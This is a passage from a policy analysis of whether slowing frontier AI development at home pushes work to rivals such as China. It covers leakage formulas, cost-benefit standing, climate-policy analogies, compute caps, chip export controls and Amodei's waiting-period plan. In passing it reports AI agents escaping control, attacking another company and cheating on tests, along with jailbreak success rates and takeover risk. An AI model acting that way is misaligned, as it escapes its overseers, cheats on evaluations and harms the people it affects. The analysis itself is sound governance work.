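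Companies and governments can change their decisions about open release, and American companies also release open models. The easiest model to break in Gray Swan's November contest was an open one from Nvidia. 11.4% of attempts against it succeeded, compared with 0.3% against the hardest model. Bessent has called for more American open models. If more American companies published their weights, the two countries' misuse risks would become more similar, and k would fall even though the world would be more dangerous.

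### Would an authoritarian lead be worse?

Amodei thinks it matters which country leads in AI, even if the AI works as intended. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he warned that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would take risks with alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) that American companies are careful to prevent. Even if the Chinese projects avoided disaster, he wrote, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones. He has also argued that AI could remove a limit on repression, because rulers now depend on soldiers and police who may refuse orders.

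More capable Chinese AI could do more political harm even if it passed every Chinese safety test, because those tests partly check whether a model follows the government's political line. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Chinese Communist Party's political goals come first and restrict what companies and scientists can do.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A better model doesn't produce drones without factories, minerals, energy and trained military units. A lead would also have to be large enough to overcome the other side's defences and last long enough for China to use it. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by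 fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that the Chinese government would control its own.

The race could also cause the conflict it is meant to prevent, because a large American lead might provoke China. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to a decisive advance.

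Amodei's claim about alignment is easier to check than his military argument, and the evidence for it is mixed. The best American companies score higher on safety, but OpenAI's agents have already attacked another company, which makes it hard to say that these companies are carefully preventing the risks. The military argument depends on forecasts that nobody can test yet. Bauschard finds real gaps in it, but they don't show that the danger is small, because a lasting military advantage for an authoritarian government would be serious even if it were unlikely.

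The United States can also do harm with AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, the American military used AI to help choose targets in its campaign against Iran, and some strikes caused mass civilian casualties. People in Iran and Taiwan could reasonably disagree about which country's AI is more dangerous.

This part of k is also unlikely to stay constant. A little extra development in China would barely change the balance of power if China remained well behind, but it could matter a great deal if it put China ahead.

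### A range for k

The table gives rough ratios for development in China compared with development at the three highest-scoring American companies. The shares of risk are assumptions taken from the earlier example, and the ratios are judgements informed by the evidence.

| Harm | Assumed share of risk at home | Low ratio | High ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents and loss of control | 50% | 1 | 3 |
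| Misuse by outsiders | 30% | 1.5 | 5 |
| Deliberate harm by the holder | 20% | 1 | 5 |
| **Overall k** | 100% | **about 1.2** | **4** |

The low ratio for accidents reflects the escapes at American companies and every company's poor grade for existential safety. The high ratio reflects the leading American companies' better safety practice and the lower cheating rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated at least four times as often as Anthropic's newest models. But an agent that cheats four times as often isn't necessarily four times as likely to cause a disaster.

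The evidence of a difference is strongest for misuse, because several testers found weaker safeguards and Chinese developers often publish their models' weights. The ratio should still be far below the twelvefold gaps in CAISI's 2025 tests. Safeguards have improved since then, and criminals can already download older models, so another open model adds less risk. The ratios for deliberate harm have the least evidence.

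A reasonable range for k is therefore about 1 to 4 for work that moves to China, with 2 as a middle value. k would be lower if the American company that slowed down were xAI rather than Anthropic. For work that moves to Canada, Britain or the European Union, k is probably close to 1. If the leaked work were split evenly between China and these places, the middle value would be 1.5.

Changing the assumed shares of risk makes only a modest difference to k, because every ratio in the table is between 1 and 5. A much greater fear of the Chinese government would make a bigger difference. Someone who thought AI built in China was 20 times as likely to lead to catastrophic deliberate harm would get a k of about 5 with the low ratios for accidents and misuse, and 7 with the high ones.

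## How can a cost-benefit analysis count net global risk?

To count net global risk, an analyst has to decide separately whose harm to count and whose AI development to include. An American agency might count only harm to Americans but still include the danger that Chinese AI poses to them. Governments and economists have argued for years about whose harm to count, mostly over climate policy. The second question is easier. Even a government that cares only about its own residents should count leakage, because a catastrophe that starts abroad can reach them.

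### Whose harm counts in American practice

Economists use the term "standing" for the question of whose costs and benefits count. In the United States, agencies analysing major regulations follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the 2003 version, they focus on costs and benefits to American citizens and residents, and report effects on people elsewhere separately.

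Climate policy challenged this approach. The social cost of carbon is the money value of the damage done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2010 the Obama administration adopted a figure that counted damage anywhere in the world. *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits* (Gayer and Viscusi, 2016) explains that the administration's experts put the United States' share of that damage at about 7% to 23%. A 2014 Environmental Protection Agency proposal to limit emissions from power stations would have brought climate benefits of about $30 billion in 2030, at a cost of $7.3 billion. If the agency had counted only benefits to Americans, the climate benefits would have been $2.1 billion to $6.9 billion, less than the cost. The proposal's total expected benefits exceeded its cost either way, because the agency also expected large benefits from cleaner air.

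*Think Global* (Howard and Schwartz, 2017) describes a case where the choice seems to have mattered more. In 2015 the US Forest Service considered allowing new coal mines on federal land in Colorado. Its draft analysis found the plan acceptable if it counted only harm to Americans, but suggested that doing nothing might be better if it counted harm to everyone. The Forest Service proposed to go ahead. After academics and environmental groups objected, it dropped the domestic figures and lowered its estimate of the emissions, and it still recommended approval.

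OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) gave agencies more freedom. They would still usually focus on effects on Americans, but could include effects on foreigners in the main analysis if, for example, this would encourage other countries to cooperate. An agency that counted benefits to foreigners generally had to count costs to them too. OMB also said agencies should count how Americans would be affected by policy changes that a regulation might provoke abroad. It thought such effects were especially likely when a regulation concerned a global public good, which benefits every country whether or not that country helps provide it. Protection from an AI catastrophe fits that description well.

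Agencies had to use the new version for proposed rules from March 2024 and for other final rules from January 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. An executive order from the White House (2025) then directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB did in February 2025. In May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of OMB's regulatory office, set a stricter policy for greenhouse gases in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025). He told agencies to consider only domestic effects unless an analysis of effects abroad was required.

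An agency can still count AI leakage. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, harm to Americans counts wherever it starts. But the circular applies only to agencies, and Congress can pass a law without a cost-benefit analysis. If Congress passed Amodei's mandatory wait between models, the Congressional Budget Office would estimate the effect on the federal budget, not on the chance of a catastrophe.

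### The argument over a global figure

Gayer and Viscusi think a cost-benefit analysis should normally count only the benefits to the people who pay. A state that cleans up a river has no reason to count the benefits to states downstream unless the federal government covers part of the cost, and no world government pays the United States to cut its emissions. They also find that American law focuses on domestic effects. In 1991, a Canadian mining company complained that regulators had ignored how an asbestos ban would affect foreign workers. The court held that the regulators did not have to consider people outside the United States.

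Gayer and Viscusi accept two reasons for giving some weight to benefits abroad. Americans may care about people in other countries, though usually less than they care about themselves, so this justifies only partial weight. American emissions cuts may also lead other countries to make cuts that benefit Americans, which economists call reciprocity. But other countries might instead do less if the United States did more. Gayer and Viscusi estimate that switching from the domestic to the global figure multiplies the benefits by between 4.4 and 14.3. They consider this an arbitrary way to account for reciprocity, which nobody has measured.

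Howard and Schwartz reply that if every country counted only harm to itself, all would do too little, and the United States would be worse off. They see the global figure as an opening move in a repeated game, in which countries reward cooperation with cooperation. They calculated that Americans would gain at least $54 billion to $544 billion by 2030 if other countries kept the climate pledges they made before the 2015 Paris conference. They also cite a 2016 ruling in which an appeals court accepted the use of global benefits in a rule on commercial refrigerators. Together with the asbestos case, the ruling suggests that courts may give agencies some choice.

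Kotchen (2016), in *Which Social Cost of Carbon*, tries to make the reciprocity argument more precise by identifying conditions under which a country would use the global social cost of carbon out of self-interest. Climate Impact Lab's *Calculating the Climate Reciprocity Ratio for the US* treats reciprocity as a leading argument for using the global figure. Reciprocity is negative leakage, and the evidence for it is thin. In Sturm and Weimann's experiment, most followers took advantage of a leader who held back. Gayer and Viscusi are therefore right that an analyst shouldn't simply assume reciprocity.

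Howard and Schwartz's other argument, that harm abroad often spreads to the United States, is stronger, particularly for AI. When floods hit Thailand in 2011, for example, Americans paid more for computers because Thailand made so many of the world's hard drives. The models behind the social cost of carbon largely ignore such effects, so the 7% to 23% range is probably too low. An AI system that escaped its developer's control, or a disease designed with the help of AI, would cross borders much more directly than the effects of a flood.

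Measuring reciprocity cannot answer the moral question of what a nation owes to another that it damages, which Sunstein (2021) raises in *Climate Change Cosmopolitanism*. Someone who thinks it owes a great deal will want to count harm to foreigners even if their governments do nothing in return.

### Why leakage counts either way

The two sides largely agree on whose development to include. Gayer and Viscusi favour a domestic scope, but they still want analysts to estimate how an American cut changes emissions worldwide, including through other countries' responses. Howard and Schwartz's whole case depends on those responses. Leaving out leakage because it happens abroad would be a mistake, because AI development in one country might hurt people in another.

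For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, counting foreign lives changes the size of a rule's benefit, but leakage can turn the benefit into a loss. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. That saves 34,000 lives on average if the analyst counts only the 340 million Americans, and 820,000 if the analyst counts all 8.2 billion people. If leakage meant that the rule actually raised the chance by 0.01 points, both analysts would find it harmful, with average losses of 34,000 and 820,000 lives.

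Scope also affects the relative hazard, k, if some of the harm would stay in one country. Suppose 60% of the risk to Americans from American AI work comes from catastrophes that would spread everywhere, and 40% comes from accidents that would hurt only people in the country where they happened. If the work moves abroad and is just as dangerous there, a global analyst sets k at 1. A domestic analyst sets it at 0.6, because the local accidents would now hurt people abroad instead. If the leakage rate, L, is 50%, the global analyst finds that 50% of the reduction in risk remains, and the domestic analyst finds that 70% does. The 20% difference is risk that the rule has shifted onto foreigners, which Graham and Wiener call a risk transfer. Publishing both results would show readers the size of this transfer.

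### Risk that grows with the amount of development

A simple rule covers risks, such as accidents, that grow with the amount of AI work. Let R be the risk that a slowdown removes at home. A share L of the halted work reappears abroad, where each unit is k times as dangerous, so the slowdown adds LkR abroad. The net reduction is

R − LkR = R(1 − Lk)

The share of the home risk reduction that remains after leakage is 1 − Lk. The slowdown reduces global risk if L is below 1/k, the break-even leakage rate, and increases it if L is above that rate. The inputs in this table are illustrative.

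| L | k | Share that survives (1 − Lk) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 3 | 58% | Risk falls by a little over half as much as intended |
| 70% | 2 | −40% | Risk rises by 40% of the intended cut |
| −30% | 2 | 160% | Risk falls by more than intended |

In the last row, rivals do 30 units less work for every 100 that stop at home. Because their work is twice as dangerous, this reduces risk as much as stopping another 60 units at home would. If leakage is negative, as it is here, dangerous AI abroad is a reason to slow down, although people usually cite it as a reason not to. The slowdown then also reduces some of the most dangerous work.

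The earlier range of k for work that moves to China was about 1 to 4. The break-even leakage rate is 100% if k is 1, 50% if it is 2 and 25% if it is 4. If work leaks to several countries, the analyst calculates Lk for each and adds the results. Suppose 20% of the halted work reappears in China, where k is 2, and 10% in Canada, where k is 1. Leakage then cancels half of the risk reduction, 40% through China and 10% through Canada.

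The rule leaves out any change in the danger of work that rivals were already doing. That change could matter more than leakage, so an analyst with good evidence about L could still get the answer badly wrong. Suppose no work leaks, k is 2, and a rival already does five times as much work as the slowdown stops at home. If a chance to catch up makes the rival slightly more reckless, so that k rises to 2.1, the extra risk is 5 × 0.1, or half of the home reduction. If the rival instead feels less pressure and k falls to 1.9, the total reduction is 1.5 times the home reduction.

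### Risk that depends on who is first

The simple rule doesn't suit a danger that arises mainly when someone first builds a certain kind of system. To estimate that danger, an analyst needs to know how likely each country is to build such a system first and how dangerous its system would be.

Let p be the chance that the home country is first. Let h be the chance of catastrophe if it is, and H the chance if a rival is first. Without a slowdown, the total risk is

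ph + (1 − p)H

Suppose the slowdown makes the home system safer, reducing h by d, but also reduces the home country's chance of being first by x. The total risk becomes

(p − x)(h − d) + (1 − p + x)H

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives

change in risk = x(H − h) − (p − x)d

The first term is the harm from raising a more dangerous rival's chance of being first. The second is the benefit of a safer home system, which counts only if the home country is still first.

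In an illustrative case, the home country has a 90% chance of being first (p), its hazard is 10% (h), and the rival's hazard is 15% (H). The risk without a slowdown is 10.5%. The slowdown cuts the home country's hazard by three percentage points (d = 0.03) and its chance of being first by ten percentage points (x = 0.1). The home country then has an 80% chance of being first with a 7% hazard, and the rival has a 20% chance with a 15% hazard, so the risk is 5.6% plus 3%, or 8.6%. The slowdown reduces the risk even though it doubles the rival's chance of being first.

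The change is zero when x equals pd/(H − h + d), which is about 0.34 here, so the home country's chance of being first could fall from 90% to about 56% before the slowdown did more harm than good. This threshold depends heavily on how dangerous the rival's system would be.

| Hazard if the rival is first (H) | Break-even x | Home country's chance of being first at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0% |
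| 15% | 0.34 | 56% |
| 30% | 0.12 | 78% |
| 50% | 0.06 | 84% |

Someone who thinks a rival's system would be five times as dangerous, as in the last row, should accept a slowdown only if it shrinks the lead very little. There is no reason to worry about the lead, at least for this kind of catastrophe, if they think the rival's system would be equally dangerous.

The benefit also depends on what developers do with the extra time. If they wait without making the system any safer, d is zero, and the slowdown raises the risk from 10.5% to 11%. With x at 0.1, they need to cut the hazard by only about 0.6 percentage points to offset that increase. A slowdown of the same length could therefore reduce the risk if developers had to use it to test and fix the system.

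The hardest input to estimate is probably x. The two-month delay that Lifland estimated for a mandatory wait would cut a seven-month American lead to about five months, or six if half of Chinese progress depends on American work. But the chance of being first also depends on luck, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, so it can't be read directly from the length of the lead. The slowdown may also change H. If it brought the rival close enough to gamble, and H rose to 20%, the total risk in the example would be 9.6% instead of 8.6%, still lower than without the slowdown.

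### When the inputs are uncertain

Because analysts won't have a single reliable value for L or k, they can start by calculating the surviving share for a range of both. These values are again illustrative.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L = −30%** | 130% | 160% | 220% |
| **L = 14%** | 86% | 72% | 44% |
| **L = 50%** | 50% | 0% | −100% |

If all nine combinations were equally likely, about 74% of the reduction would remain on average. But one combination cancels the whole benefit, and another makes the world more dangerous. A government should see the full range of outcomes, because it may be able to change the rule to make the worst ones less likely.

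Multiplying the average L by the average k can also give the wrong answer, because the two may rise together. Suppose there are two equally likely outcomes. In one, a few projects move to Canada, so L is 10% and k is 1. In the other, a hostile government launches a crash programme, so L is 50% and k is 3. Using the averages, 30% and 2, we would calculate that 40% of the reduction survives. But 90% survives in the first outcome and −50% in the second, so the true average is 20%. Using the averages would instead understate how much survives if most of the leaked work would go to careful countries.

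When the range is too wide for a useful average, the analyst can simply ask whether L is likely to be above the break-even rate. OMB calls this threshold analysis and recommends it for effects an agency cannot value. With k at 2, for example, the break-even rate is 50%, so officials only have to decide whether a higher rate is plausible. They don't have to choose between estimates of 5% and 25%, because the slowdown reduces risk at both rates.

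### Counting the same effect twice

The two rules describe different kinds of danger, and an analyst can use both as long as each harm is counted in only one. Criminals' misuse of AI might go into the simple rule, since more development gives them more systems to misuse. A rival government's use of the first very powerful system to dominate other countries belongs in the second. An analyst who has already included that danger in H should not also raise k for it, because that would count it against the slowdown twice.

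The global figure creates a similar problem in the other direction. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, described it as a kind of proxy for policy changes that American rules would bring about abroad. An analyst who counts harm to foreigners for this reason, and also sets L at −30% because rivals will slow down too, counts the rivals' response twice. If the analyst instead counts the harm because foreigners' lives matter, there is no double counting, since the harm to them is separate from their governments' behaviour.

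A slowdown delays useful AI as well as dangerous AI, but leakage offsets part of that loss for the world. Suppose a rule costs the home economy $100 billion in AI products and services, and developers abroad produce $14 billion more. The world loses $86 billion, but the home country loses close to $100 billion unless its residents can buy the foreign products. An analyst who counts the danger of leaked work to everyone on earth should also count its benefits to everyone. Gayer and Viscusi recommend this consistency in climate policy, and OMB required something similar in 2023.

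The benefits of AI could be large enough to matter even when weighed against a catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 600,000 more deaths. A cut of about 0.007 percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone would save as many lives on average. The earlier example's cut of 1.9 points is far larger, but that example used invented hazards, and a mild rule might achieve much less.

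### What studies of catastrophic AI risk leave out

Economists and philosophers have begun to apply cost-benefit analysis to AI catastrophes, but mostly to ask how much to spend on preventing them. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman suggest that a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters could cost less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. For a population of 333 million, that reduction would save an expected 333,000 American lives, at about $1.2 million each. American agencies routinely value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the package appears to be well worth its cost even without counting benefits to foreigners or future generations.

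Thornley and Shulman take the reduction in risk as given and do not estimate how rivals would respond. This omission matters little for spending on safety research, since the results may also help developers abroad, but it would matter a great deal if someone used the same figures to justify a pause. At $10 million a life, the benefits would be about $3.3 trillion, and the costs would be 12% of that. A slowdown with the same costs and intended benefits would be worthwhile only if more than 12% of the risk reduction remained after leakage. If k were 2, the highest acceptable L would be 44% rather than 50%, because the slowdown would have to reduce risk by enough to justify its costs.

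In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP in the COVID-19 pandemic to address a death risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large. His model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce that danger, even with no weight given to future generations.

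An earlier Jones paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, is more relevant to a slowdown. It considers a society that can use AI to grow much faster but faces a small chance of extinction each year it does so, and can stop using it at any time. In one version, people accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for the growth. In another version, where extra income matters less to people who are already rich, they accept a much smaller chance.

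In that model, stopping ends the risk because a single decision-maker controls all AI. A country that stops alone gives up the growth but still faces the risk from abroad. Suppose the country accounts for 70% of the world's risk. Stopping removes that 70% if nothing leaks, but removes no risk if L is 50% and k is 2. Jones' results are therefore a better guide for a joint global decision than for one country's.

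No government appears to have published an impact assessment that estimates leakage from a frontier AI rule. The European Commission's 2021 assessment of the AI Act estimated compliance costs in detail, such as €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, but it didn't estimate a leakage rate or the danger of AI work that might move elsewhere. Leaving these out was reasonable because the rules mostly concerned products such as hiring software, whose failures would mainly hurt people where companies used them. The same omission would be much harder to defend for a rule meant to prevent a global catastrophe.

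### Are the numbers just invented?

One objection to such an analysis is that nobody knows the inputs. Clark made the same objection to the social cost of carbon. He told agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions because the uncertainties, including those about future economic growth, population and technology, were "too great". He argued that such figures would mislead the public and lead officials to weigh highly uncertain benefits against much more certain costs.

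The objection is stronger for AI than for carbon. Climate scientists have long records of temperatures and emissions, yet Gayer and Viscusi cite estimates of the social cost of carbon that range from a few dollars a tonne to several hundred. Nobody has any record of how often very powerful AI systems cause catastrophes. An analyst who wants to reject a slowdown can raise H until the formula supports rejecting it, and one who wants to approve it can raise d until the formula supports approval. A result as precise as 8.6% may then look like a finding, although it only reflects the value the analyst assumed.

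Someone who leaves a number out of an analysis or argument still assumes a value for it, but doesn't have to defend that value. An agency that puts no value on climate damage treats it as zero when it adds up the costs and benefits. An analysis of an AI slowdown that doesn't mention leakage assumes that L is zero. A politician who says that a slowdown would only help China assumes that L or x is large and that the benefits at home are small.

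The formulas are more useful for testing such claims than for predicting the risk. In the earlier example, the slowdown cuts the home hazard from 10% to 7% and lowers the home country's chance of being first by ten percentage points. It would increase the risk only if H were above 34%, or 3.4 times the original home hazard. Someone who opposes this slowdown because of the rival has to argue that the rival's system would be that dangerous or that the estimates of x and d are wrong. Test results for the rival's models are at least some evidence of how dangerous its system would be, and the home developers' record of finding and fixing faults before release is evidence on d.

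## Which rules leak least?

A cap on research compute would probably leak least among the stronger slowdowns if it covered a country's companies wherever they trained their models, especially if the government also controlled chip exports. Companies could still use their chips to serve customers, so they would have less reason to sell them or move abroad.

A low leakage rate, L, isn't enough to recommend a rule, though, because a rule with a higher L can still reduce global risk more. Suppose a mild rule stops 10 units of work at home with an L of 5%, and a strict rule stops 60 units with an L of 30%. If the relative hazard, k, is 2, the mild rule reduces net global risk by the equivalent of 9 units and the strict rule by 24.

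### What climate policy does about leakage

Europe uses a test to choose the industries it protects with free emissions permits. Officials multiply a sector's trade intensity (imports plus exports as a share of its European market) by the kilograms of carbon dioxide it emits per euro of value added. The sector qualifies if the result is above 0.2. A sector with a trade intensity of 30% and emissions of 2 kilograms per euro scores 0.6 and qualifies. A sector with a trade intensity of 60% but emissions of only 0.2 kilograms per euro scores 0.12 and does not. Sectors that score between 0.15 and 0.2 can ask for a further assessment. The number of free permits depends on a benchmark, the average emissions of the cleanest tenth of plants making the same product, so a plant that emits more than the benchmark still has to buy some.

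An AI version of this test could score a rule by multiplying its cost to a developer by how easily the developer's work could move. A disclosure law like California's SB 53 would score close to zero because it costs developers very little, so a government wouldn't need to compensate anyone for it.

Governments could also adapt tradable permits to research compute, which would give AI companies a reason to slow down that a simple exemption does not. Each developer would get free permits for half the research compute it used last year, could sell any it didn't use, and would lose its permits if it moved its research abroad. It would then have a financial reason to stay and could earn money by doing less research. The drawback is that one rich developer could buy everyone else's permits and continue at nearly full speed, even though total research compute fell.

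California's 2006 climate law requires regulators to minimise leakage as far as feasible. Regulators give factories free permits in proportion to their output, and require companies that import electricity to hold permits for the emissions from generating it. Suppliers can get around the import rule through resource shuffling. For example, a company with a dam and a coal plant outside California can send the dam's electricity to California and the coal plant's to the customers who used to get the dam's. California's reported emissions fall, but total emissions stay the same. The state forbids this, although regulators can find it hard to distinguish from ordinary trade. The AI equivalent would be Josephson's case of a developer that sells a partly trained model in California and the finished one elsewhere.

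The European Union's carbon border charge applies to steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity imported from January 2026. In the models that Branger and Quirion reviewed, average leakage was 14% without border charges and 6% with them. The charge will gradually replace free permits, finishing in 2034. Suppose making a tonne of imported steel causes two tonnes of emissions, the benchmark is 1.5 tonnes and permits cost €80 per tonne of emissions. In 2026, European steelmakers still get free permits for 97.5% of the benchmark. The importer gets the same allowance and pays for the remaining 0.54 tonnes, or €43. In 2034 the importer will pay for both tonnes, or €160, minus any carbon price the steelmaker has paid abroad.

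Trade figures from 2026 are a poor test of the charge because it is still small, importers don't buy their first certificates until February 2027, and some had a reason to stock up before it began. The charge may already have influenced other governments. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market, partly so that its exporters would pay for their carbon at home instead of in Europe. The charge doesn't protect European exports, because a European steelmaker selling in Turkey gets no refund of the carbon price it paid in Europe.

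### How the AI remedies compare

Each of the main AI remedies addresses a different route for leakage, and most have an obvious gap.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for any model sold in the country | Customers switching to less careful developers | Fewer products, trade disputes | Models that developers use only in-house |
| Laws that follow companies abroad | Companies moving projects to foreign sites | Clashes with host governments | Staff who join foreign companies |
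| Duties on cloud providers | Developers renting chips abroad | Paperwork, lost customers | Providers outside the law's reach |
| Chip export controls | Freed chips reaching a rival | Lost sales, retaliation | Smuggling and the rival's own chips |
| Protection of model weights | Theft of finished models | Staff time, slower work | Published research and hiring |
| Cap on research compute | Chips falling idle and companies losing income | Slower research, audits | Methods that need less compute |
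| Rules that relax if rivals race | Loss of the lead | Uncertainty for companies | Rivals that hide their progress |
| Coalition of countries | Moves from one member to another | Concessions to reluctant members | Outsiders with enough chips |

A rule for models sold in the country is the closest counterpart to a carbon border charge, and it suits some slowdowns better than others. Regulators can test whether a foreign model helps people make weapons, but they can't tell from the finished model whether its developer waited sixty days before using the previous one for research. Europe has a milder version of this problem with steel, and officials use a default figure with a mark-up when an importer can't document a product's emissions. An AI regulator could similarly assume that a developer that refuses inspection has broken the rule, and ban its models. Domestic businesses would then lose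 access to cheap foreign models, and the ban would do little about models that people could already download.

### Following the chips

Since 19 November, a US rule has made data centres abroad part of the country's chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to stop companies from getting around those controls by using data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the site will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or certain other countries.

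The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the agency's measure of computing power. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each. OpenAI's Abilene site had over a hundred times that number of newer chips by the end of 2025. The rule adds together sites that function as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing the work among them. Data centres that already provide this much computing to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

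The rule makes it harder for Chinese developers to rent chips freed up by an American slowdown, but it would do little to stop American developers from escaping the slowdown. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but makes an exception for qualifying buyers with American headquarters. It also formally repeals a control on exporting model weights, which the government had already said it wouldn't enforce. An American developer could therefore still have chips in Johor, Malaysia, and send its models there.

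To close that gap, Congress could require American cloud companies to report training runs above a certain size by any customer, American or foreign. Since five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, the rule would cover most of the places where a developer might train. Some customers would object to telling the government about their research, and a few might switch to providers in the Gulf. Regulators would still need export controls to limit how many chips those providers could offer.

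### Keeping the chips in use

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap that would let a company keep all its chips. In their example, a developer uses 64% of its compute for research that makes AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. Under the cap, the share for this research falls to about a fifth, and the share for serving customers rises to 51%. Safety research and filters that block misuse each rise from 4% to 11%. The company has few idle chips to sell and more income from customers, although some of its researchers may still look for jobs elsewhere.

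They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add about a year before the "intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They think a year probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use that time to set up something more lasting.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on AI research requires verified reports of how companies use their compute, because otherwise they can do forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching. This applies to both caps and waits between models. Chips in a foreign data centre are an obvious place to hide such work, so the reports would have to cover a company's computing worldwide, including what it rents.

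In the fuller version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

### Protecting the models

According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), one advantage of slowing down at home is that China would have less to copy and steal. Better security would reduce that advantage but still leave the United States better off.

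In the earlier example where half of Chinese progress depends on American work, a year of American development at half speed cuts a seven-month lead to four months, and L is −50%. If better security had stopped all the copying, China would make only six months of progress a year whether or not the United States slowed down. The United States at half speed would also make six months of progress, so the lead would stay at seven months, even though L would be zero, which looks worse than −50%.

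No company could stop all copying, but companies have many security weaknesses they can fix. Anthropic found and repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems while it was delaying its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

### Rules with an exit

A slowdown could end automatically if rivals refused to join it. Under the pause Lifland favours, the United States would resume development only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. American developers would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China by other means.

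A law could also tie the slowdown to the size of the lead. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, develops AI at half speed, and must return to full speed when the lead falls to three months. The slowdown lasts eight months if Chinese progress doesn't depend on American work, and 16 months if half of it does. A rival would also have some reason not to speed up, because it would know that doing so would end the slowdown.

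A conditional rule only works if officials can see what the rival is doing. If they find out about Chinese progress six months late, the lead will already be gone in the first case and down to a month and a half in the second. CSIS thought a major Chinese advance might stay hidden for one or two years. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has urged American intelligence agencies to collect and analyse more information about foreign AI development. American companies that wanted the slowdown to end would also have a reason to exaggerate how close China was.

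### Amodei's plan

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take out of order. The first is to embed outside evaluators in each frontier AI company, with roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Banks already work with government supervisors in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.

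Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This would prevent a domestic version of leakage, in which a careful company slows down and its American competitors take its customers. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law often forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

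The last step is for democracies to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance. Meanwhile, Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the machines for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China.

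In November, Amodei turned the plan into principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, embedded evaluators would become compulsory, and the government could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen that wait substantially.

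The 60-day wait should leak very little because it leaves most work undisturbed. Researchers keep their jobs and chips, and continue with the previous model. For the same reason, it wouldn't delay superintelligence by much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The delay is about four months, rather than 60 days, because the wait applies to one new model after another. Amodei's own case for slowing down was that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

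Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If six more generations of Claude would take AI to the danger point, as he assumed, the waits would add up to 84 days. A short wait could still be useful practice for a longer one, as Lifland acknowledges.

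*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) finds that a cap slows research immediately, while a wait has more lasting benefits. It slightly favours the cap but describes using both as ideal. Using both would free more researchers and give companies more reason to leave than a wait alone would, so the worldwide reporting and export controls would be more necessary.

Lifland's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about what one country can achieve. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is far shorter, so the United States would need China to slow down too. Amodei mentions international coordination only briefly in his November essay, and seems to expect most of the risk reduction to come from American action.

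### A deal that China might accept

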